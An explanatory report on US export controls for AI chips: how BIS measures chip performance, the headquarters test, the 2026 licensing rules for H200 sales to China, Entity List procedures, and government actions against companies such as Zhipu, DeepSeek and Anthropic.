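# AI chip export controls, technology-transfer rules and the treatment of AI companies as security risks

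## Chips, export rules and the ways a government can treat a company as a security risk

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. They traditionally covered weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the aim is to limit how much computing power companies based in China can get for the most capable models. China has its own rules on foreign chips and on AI technology that leaves the country.

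Officials can also use these laws, and others on foreign investment and government purchasing, against individual companies. Governments have used them, for quite different reasons, against Chinese model developers such as Zhipu, the American chip designer Nvidia, the Emirati technology group G42 and the American AI developer Anthropic.

### Why AI companies need so many chips

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer runs a huge body of text and other data through the model, measures the errors, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeats. Each repetition mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Specialised chips do this far faster than ordinary processors, and engineers can split the work among thousands of chips if fast cables link them.

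The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, as developers used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. The largest training run it lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that peak, a single H100 would need about 40,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them a little under five months.

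Running a trained model also takes chips, because each answer requires more of the same arithmetic. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, and Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than one million.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, gives four reasons why controlling chips is a convenient way to regulate AI. Large data centres are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. The supply chain is also narrow, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Data and algorithms lack most of these advantages, since anyone who has downloaded a file can easily copy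 it.

The argument has a weakness, which the paper partly concedes. Most users rent computing power from a cloud company and never possess a chip. The cloud company can cut off a customer, but the government that approved the original chip shipment does not automatically learn who the customer is. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which models run inside it. Controlling chips therefore controls AI only if someone also monitors what the chips' owners do with them, and much of the rule-making since 2022 has been an attempt to add that monitoring.

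### Licences and the law behind them

An export licence is official permission for a particular seller to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which commercial and dual-use items need a licence, handles applications and enforces compliance. It also publishes a licence review policy for each kind of case, which often matters more than the licence requirement itself. Applicants should expect refusal under a presumption of denial, while under case-by-case review officials weigh the facts of each application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved some exports to China, including Nvidia's H200 chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

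BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, which lapsed unless Congress renewed them, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Act, now in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, directs the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, to keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy. The Secretary may require licences, attach conditions to them, and suspend or revoke them. BIS can also notify a single company that it needs a licence for something its competitors may still ship without one.

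Applicants get a few protections. Under the licensing provisions of the U.S. Code, Commerce must give the reason for a denial and may not charge a fee for considering an application, and Congress recorded its view that decisions should generally take no more than 30 days. Protection against a change in the rules is much thinner, because BIS can bring a new control into force without first publishing a draft for comment. Nor does BIS always hold the pen. Its press release of November 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The odd phrase in the title comes from an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.)

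Officials who want to sell more chips to China and officials who want to sell none can both find support in the Act's statement of policy. The statement, set out in the U.S. Code, permits export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. It lists preserving American military superiority among the purposes of controls, but it also treats American companies' competitiveness in world markets as a matter of national security. It adds that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective when buyers can get the same thing elsewhere.

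### One chip, three kinds of movement

The Act regulates three events, which the U.S. Code defines separately. Suppose that an H200 sits in a warehouse in California in December 2026.

The seller ships the chip to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. This is an export because the chip leaves the United States. If the chip changes ships in a third country on the way, it is still an export to Malaysia, because the final destination counts under the Code of Federal Regulations. The seller needs a licence unless the operator or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. BIS introduced that requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It saw a higher than normal risk of diversion in those countries, meaning that chips end up with users or in places their export terms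 do not allow.

The operator then sends the chip to a second site, in Thailand. Moving it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, so the operator has to check the US rules again, this time for Thailand. This applies even if no American is involved, because the Act also covers foreign persons who handle items under US jurisdiction.

The Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without being moved. The operator in Thailand makes such a transfer if it sells the chip to another company in the country, or keeps it and puts it to a new use. If the Thai data centre begins to rent large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China, the change of use can require a licence, as Morrison Foerster explains, even if the chip's current holder had no part in the original sale.

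Under the January 2026 rule, an H200 chip shipped from the United States to a user in China can receive case-by-case review, while the same chip sent on to China from Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. This is probably because case-by-case review depends on checks before the chip leaves the United States, including tests by an independent US laboratory.

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, so many never pass through California. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by extending US jurisdiction to certain items that foreign factories make with American technology or software. In November 2026, BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced AI chips.

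Under US law, sharing technical knowledge can count as an export even when nothing is shipped. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is a foreign national without permanent US residency, this is a deemed export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* classifies the same disclosure as a deemed reexport when it happens abroad, to a national of a third country.

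### What officials can do to a company

Four of the six main actions that US officials can take against a company come from export law. The other two come from foreign investment law and government purchasing law.

| Action | US authority | Who decides | Legal test | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach conditions to a licence | Export Control Reform Act (U.S. Code, title 50, section 4813) | BIS, with other departments taking part | No separate test; conditions must serve the Act's policy aims | It may trade, but only on the stated terms |
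| Deny, suspend or revoke a licence | Same Act, sections 4813 and 4815 | BIS, with other departments taking part | The review policy for that item and destination; refusal is compulsory if the export would significantly harm the US defence industrial base | The transaction cannot go ahead |
| Put it on the Entity List | Same Act, section 4813 | Commerce, in consultation with State, Defense, Energy and others | A finding that a foreign person threatens US national security and foreign policy | Suppliers need a licence to send it specified US-controlled items |
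| Investigate or fine it | Same Act, sections 4819 and 4820 | Commerce for civil penalties; courts for crimes | A violation of the rules; for crimes, a wilful one | Fines, loss of the right to export, prison for individuals |
| Block a foreign investment | Title 50, section 4565 | The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews; the President can prohibit | Credible evidence that the foreign investor might impair national security, where other laws are inadequate | The parties must change, abandon or undo the deal |
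| Bar it from procurement | Title 10, section 3252; Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | For defence contracts, the Secretary of Defense (now styled Secretary of War) | Under section 3252, a risk that an adversary could subvert a sensitive system, with no less intrusive remedy reasonably available | It loses covered government work, including work through contractors |

Licence conditions can cover both how much a company exports and who uses its product. For an H200 sale to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers, and that the recipient will screen its users to prevent unauthorised parties from accessing the chips over a network. Under the U.S. Code, every statement to Commerce is treated as continuing in effect,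 even after the licence is issued, so a company must report any material change as soon as it learns of it.

The same provisions set the penalties for violations. A civil fine can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the fixed sum rises with inflation, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties* guide. A company that unlawfully sells $100 million worth of servers containing AI chips could therefore be fined up to $200 million. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Liability also extends to anyone who knowingly buys, stores, finances or services an item in connection with a violation.

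The Entity List power covers only foreign persons, so it cannot be used against a company incorporated in the United States. An American company can still lose licences, pay fines or forfeit government contracts. Investment review fills a different gap, since a foreign buyer who cannot import a technology might try to buy the company that owns it. Congress addressed both export controls and investment review in 2018, when the defence bill that contained the Export Control Reform Act also significantly widened the range of deals that CFIUS can review (Shane and Scheetz, 2018, *Export Control Reform Act Paves the Way for Tighter Controls*).

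### Three grounds for suspicion

Officials reach for these powers on three different grounds, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One reason a government may treat a company as a security risk is who owns it or which state hosts it. US chip rules apply a headquarters test, under which a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever it operates. Officials do not need to show misconduct, and a clean record does not help the company much. Location alone can also bring a milder form of suspicion. For example, a Malaysian operator with no Chinese connection now needs a licence because of where it is. How far ownership should count remains unsettled. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls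 for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

A company can also come under suspicion for how it handled controlled technology, for example if it sent chips to a forbidden buyer or lied on an application. This ground for suspicion is the most familiar to lawyers. Investigators can subpoena records and inspect goods after delivery, and the accused company is entitled to a hearing before the Commerce Department imposes a civil penalty. American sellers face the same charges as foreign ones.

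The last ground for treating a company as a security risk is distrust of its conduct, regardless of foreign ownership or missing chips. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American company. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the designation followed a failed contract negotiation in which Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The procurement statute concerns the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. A supplier's open refusal of certain uses fits this wording awkwardly. Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts within days.

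Some cases rest on more than one ground. When a data centre in Thailand rents a large block of chips to a Chinese company without a licence, the rule applies because the tenant is headquartered in China, and the rental is a violation because the operator did not apply for one.

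## How chip limits and the headquarters test decide who may buy

US export law restricts who may buy advanced AI chips based on the chip's performance and on where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. BIS introduced the performance test in October 2022 and the headquarters test a year later, and has since changed the consequences of both several times.

### How BIS measures a chip

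BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform across all its processing units. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 is there because makers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A chip's TPP is therefore its advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

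Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, but each operation counts for twice as much, so the result is nearly the same. A chip's TPP is the highest result at any bit length.

Nvidia also advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. BIS counts only the lower, "dense" figure. The sparse figure would give the H200 a TPP of 31,664, above the limit of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026.

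The same sum for four chips, using the makers' published specifications, gives these results:

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | Under the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, over both |

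The MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, falls below the TPP limit by less than half a per cent. BIS probably set the limit with that chip in mind, since its rule names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the Hopper generation of the H20 and H200.

### Two rules and the chips designed to fit under them

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its processing score, calculated in essentially the same way as TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, met both, with a score of 4,992 and links that carried exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

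Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did much the same to the faster H100, which became the H800. The H800 still had the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit. Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, because the chips constantly exchange results. Engineers can partly compensate by arranging the calculation so that the chips exchange less.

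The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped link speed from the definition, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was controlled whatever its link speed. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have sold several small chips, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to combine. In a lower tier, for example, a chip needed a licence at a TPP of 2,400 if its performance density was at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 if its density was at least 3.2.

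The H20 falls just under both limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below 2,400. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, compared with the limit of 3.2. Nvidia had cut the chip's arithmetic performance to less than a sixth of the H200's.

It left the memory fast, however, because neither rule counted memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads stored numbers. Bandwidth often limits how quickly a trained model can answer. To produce each word or word fragment for a single user, the chip has to read through the model's weights. Take a model whose weights fill 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times, so on this task the H20 is only a sixth slower, despite its much lower TPP. (Serving many users at once needs more arithmetic per reading, and the H200 then pulls further ahead.)

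In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, as the company disclosed to investors. The letter followed a formula and then a revised formula for deciding which chips needed a licence. Each time, the maker had first sold a chip that complied with the rule but kept whatever ability the rule did not measure.

### What the January 2026 rule requires of the exporter

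The January 2026 rule allowed some powerful chips through on conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials had decided to release the H200 in return for a share of the proceeds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that US tariffs rose in parallel on chips within the same performance thresholds.

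The exporter has to supply a set of certifications, either with its application or before exporting the chips. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies again.

**US supply.** The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States. This covers orders for any of the company's advanced chips, so a late Blackwell delivery to an American cloud company could hold up H200s for China. The exporter must also certify that the China orders will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related production lines. When those lines are full, Nvidia would find it hard to certify this for anything except chips already in stock.

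The volume cap limits exports to China to half the chip's American shipments, counted from its launch to the date of the application. If American customers have received one million H200s, with a combined TPP of 15.8 billion, the exporter may send China up to 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 H200s. China would then have a third of the 1.5 million H200s in the two countries.

The wording of the cap is ambiguous. BIS's explanation of the rule compares numbers of units shipped, while the rule itself compares total TPP. These give the same result if only one kind of chip is counted, which is the more natural reading. But the rule refers to the TPP of "advanced-node" chips exported to China, which an official could take to include other models. On that reading, if Nvidia had already sent a million H20s, they would use up as much of the allowance as about 150,000 H200s, leaving room for 350,000 H200s.

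The cap is half of a chip's American sales, so it is zero for a chip designed only for China. Nvidia therefore could not use this route for another China-only chip like the H20, even if the chip stayed below the performance limits. BIS also requires the exporter to explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch.

**Customer checks.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will get remote access to them. It must also obtain a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and describe the site's physical security. The conditions do not include the Pentagon's 1260H list of alleged Chinese military companies, so a company on that list can still qualify unless officials find that it also meets the export rules' separate definition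 of a military end user.

If the buyer will rent out remote access to the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended users who are located in, or have a parent company headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean listing most of its customers, which is manageable if it has a few large ones but much harder if anyone can open an account.

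Buyers that rent out computing power also need BIS's agreement before they transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the application. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from training a model on licensed H200s and then publishing it for anyone to download, as Alibaba has done with many of its models. The rule does not mention publication, so it is unclear whether BIS intended this.

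**Independent testing.** Before each shipment, a laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample it chooses from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that rely on it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

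The testing is the most reliable of these safeguards, because an outsider can measure a chip in the United States. It guards against a company shipping a faster chip than it declared. Most of the other certifications concern what will happen in a Chinese data centre, so the exporter largely has to pass on what its customer says. BIS has promised to confirm the certifications' accuracy "routinely", but US officials cannot inspect a site in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

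### The headquarters test

The first chip controls depended on where the chip was going, so a Chinese company could avoid them by ordering through a subsidiary in another country. BIS responded with the headquarters test, which took effect in November 2023.

The test covers companies headquartered in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. Selling them chips for use anywhere outside the United States requires a licence. Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so a sale to its Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence, as would a sale to a subsidiary in France. A Chinese minority shareholder does not make a Malaysian company Chinese under the test. The test also does not apply when an American seller delivers a chip to a Chinese company's data centre in California, because that is not an export.

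For a year, exporters had some reason to doubt whether the headquarters test was still in force. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. The rule also moved the headquarters requirement for the more powerful class of chips into a different section of the regulations. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The requirement for the weaker class had not moved, so any gap applied only to the more powerful chips.

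The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the doubt on Sunday 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It explained that the headquarters requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. Tolomia (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson who described the guidance as a clarification of requirements in place since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said the guidance suggested that the best American chips might have been going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year. Nobody has established how many chips went to those subsidiaries.

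BIS has the stronger legal argument. The requirement never left the regulations, and the January 2026 rule had set a presumption of denial for these buyers, which would have made little sense if they needed no licence. Still, the requirement was now part of the Diffusion Rule's text, so an exporter reading the May 2025 announcement could honestly have wondered whether it no longer applied, like the rest of the rule. BIS seems to have recognised that the confusion had consequences. Its guidance allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice", and pointed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

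The November 2026 rule is clearer. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the headquarters requirement as existing law and formally removes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system. The Bureau also tells chip exporters, foundries and data centres to check their customers for direct or indirect ownership or control by Chinese persons.

### Easier to license in China than in Malaysia

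Under the headquarters test and the January 2026 rule, a chip export can, oddly, face stricter review when it goes to a Chinese company's data centre abroad than when it goes to one in China. If Nvidia ships an H200 from California to an Alibaba data centre in China, officials review the application case by case. If it ships the same chip to an Alibaba subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies a presumption of denial, even though the exporter could offer the same certificates.

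This difference is hard to justify on security grounds alone. American investigators can generally do more in Malaysia than in China, and a Chinese military user could more easily reach chips at home. BIS did not explain it in the rule. It may have wanted a simple policy for foreign subsidiaries, which had been a route to chips much better than the H200. It may also have given subsidiaries little thought, because the decision it was carrying out concerned sales to China.

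Under the November 2026 rule, an application to supply a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company gets case-by-case review. The rules as written therefore give a Chinese company a better chance of renting an H200 in Malaysia than of owning one there.

BIS can still grant licenses under a presumption of denial, and reports of the first deliveries suggest that it may have done so. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received H200s, but that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong would meet that condition without conflicting with the January rule, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the chips were to go to Southeast Asia,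 BIS would have had to set aside its presumption of denial.

### Many approvals and few deliveries

The fullest figures on licences come from records that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November 2026 using a power under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS normally keeps these records confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are the approved buyers Baidu and BYD, although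 the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

The total combines Nvidia and AMD chips, so it does not show how many H200s BIS licensed. It also cannot be used to check the volume cap. If every chip in the total had been an H200, Nvidia would have needed to sell about 1.76 million H200s in the United States to stay within the cap.

The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the earliest came before the January rule took effect, when the presumption of denial still formally applied. Some of the reviews may also have been hurried. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve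 H200 sales faster. These sources are unnamed, but their claim matters because case-by-case review is strict only if staff examine each case carefully.

Deliveries came much more slowly. EconoTimes notes that the records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", which fits what officials were telling Congress at the time:

- In February 2026 the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, David Peters, told the House committee that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
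- In May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, and none had received any.
- In July Kessler told the same committee that shipments had begun but amounted to "very few", as The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports.

Part of the delay came from Beijing, which had its own import approvals.

Larger sales followed and then stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as saying on a 17 November earnings call that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000, roughly a tenth of what BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. Some of the products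 may have been H20s rather than H200s, since both are Hopper chips. Kress also said on the call that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

The January rule appears to be still in force. The November 2026 rule changed many of the surrounding rules, but Morrison Foerster does not list the H200 review policy among the main changes. Exporters of the H200 or MI325X can therefore probably still apply on the January terms.

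## How AI companies are put on government blacklists

Two US government lists matter most to Chinese AI companies. The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what a company may receive, while the Pentagon's 1260H list mainly limits what it may sell to the Pentagon. This is why the Commerce Department could approve chips for Tencent a year after the Pentagon listed it.

### How the Entity List works

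The interagency End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and its other members are the departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, any of these departments can propose a company, and the committee normally votes within 30 days of receiving the proposal and its supporting evidence. A simple majority is enough to add a company. A department that loses the vote can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President.

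The legal standard is low. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company doesn't have to have broken any law. The regulation gives examples of such conduct, including obstructing an inspection of exported goods, but the committee can also act on conduct that isn't listed.

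Most companies learn of the decision from the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The entry states the licence requirement, the review policy and a reason, which is often a single sentence, but BIS does not publish the evidence behind it.

For a Chinese AI company, the licence requirement usually covers every item under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary laptops and office software that would otherwise need no licence. BIS normally applies a presumption of denial. The headquarters test already required a licence for advanced AI chips, so the listing mostly removes the chance of a favourable review. Americans may still buy from a listed company, and the company may still download openly published software, which is generally outside the export rules. The listing also does not block access to capital. Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong a year after BIS listed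 it.

A company can ask the committee in writing to remove it from the list, giving its reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that preparing this request takes 15 hours, which is probably too low for a company trying to rebut evidence it has not seen. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

Listed companies have little recourse in American courts. Judges normally review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them set aside a decision that is arbitrary or not properly explained. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export decisions from that review. A listed company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are much harder to win.

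### SenseTime, Inspur and Zhipu

BIS listed these three Chinese AI companies for quite different reasons.

| Company | Listed | BIS's stated reason | Military ground? | Access to US technology a ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime, a developer of facial recognition | October 2019 | Involvement in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang | No | No |
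| Inspur Group, a maker of servers | March 2023 | Acquiring and trying to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation | Yes | Yes, though BIS did not single out chips |
| Zhipu, a developer of language models | January 2025 | Advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research | Yes | No |

SenseTime's listing was a human-rights measure. BIS announced it together with the listings of Xinjiang police bodies and several other surveillance companies, and the stated reason did not depend on whether SenseTime had bought American chips.

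Only Inspur's listing was based on what the company bought. American companies supplied many of the processors for Inspur's servers, so the licence requirement directly affected the purchases BIS objected to.

In Zhipu's case, BIS objected to the research itself. It did not publicly name a military customer, contract or product, and its published wording could describe almost any leading Chinese AI laboratory. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether BIS had proof that Zhipu worked for the Chinese military or inferred it from the company's state funding and the general usefulness of language models.

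### Subsidiaries and the 50 per cent rule

An Entity List entry covers only the legal entities it names. When BIS listed Inspur Group in 2023, suppliers could still supply its separately incorporated subsidiaries, as long as the goods didn't need a licence for another reason and weren't meant for the parent. Two years later, BIS listed six of the subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan, for their part in building supercomputers for military use.

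In September 2025 BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule to try to avoid pursuing companies one by one. The rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company that is at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities (Federal Register, 2025). Stakes are added together, so a cloud provider is covered if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 25 per cent. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns half of a data-centre operator, the listed company's economic share of the operator is only 30 per cent, but the operator is covered because the holding company is covered and owns half of it.

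BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, after six weeks in force, as part of a trade truce with China. It estimated that the suspension would spare companies 245 licence applications over the year. That figure probably understates the rule's reach, because a supplier that cannot trace a customer's owners may refuse the order instead of applying for a licence.

The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the same truce. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry also extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations for two months from 10 November, citing the latest round of trade talks.

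In 2025 BIS promised to keep evaluating the security interests at stake during the pause, but it announced no result when it extended the suspension. The two-month term, which matches China's, suggests that the timetable depends on the trade talks.

### DeepSeek: approved for listing, then left off

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, became known worldwide in January 2025 when it released R1, a low-cost reasoning model. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List later that year, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. BIS never published the listing. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) reported that the reason for the listing was support for China's military and intelligence operations.

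American officials and members of Congress have made the case against DeepSeek in public, piece by piece.

In April 2025 the US House select committee on China reported that DeepSeek appeared to have tens of thousands of Nvidia chips and might have obtained some of them in breach of export controls. The committee drew on an industry estimate of about 60,000 chips: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Most of these could have been lawful purchases. DeepSeek's parent company bought A100s before the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold the H800 legally in China until late 2023, and the H20 needed no licence until April 2025. Only the H100s would point clearly to a violation.

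Two months later an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. In February 2026 another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. This would be a far more serious breach, because BIS has not licensed Blackwell chips for China. Neither official published evidence.

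In response to the first official, Nvidia said its own review showed that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. When the press reported in December 2025 that Blackwells had been smuggled, Nvidia said it had seen no evidence to support the reports.

DeepSeek has said little in reply to the accusations, but its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, gives 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million chip-hours for the training run. That is 1,361 hours per chip, or about 57 days, so the account is at least internally consistent. But the report does not give DeepSeek's total stock of chips, which could be much larger. Nvidia's statement has a similar limit, since a chipmaker knows more about its direct customers than about who bought from resellers.

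**Military support.** The State Department official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers, and that it had provided technology services to military research institutes. The procurement records are limited evidence of support because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a military contractor can download a model and name it in a tender without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. Providing services to military institutes would require DeepSeek's involvement, but the official gave no details of those services.

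In January 2026 the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited Nvidia's own records in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. He wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s, and that the Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models. He acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for that military to depend on American technology.

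The House committee alleged that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state telecoms company on the 1260H list. DeepSeek's own privacy policy says that it stores user data on servers in China. The State Department official said that DeepSeek also shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The Chinese foreign ministry generally responds that the government does not require companies to collect or store data illegally.

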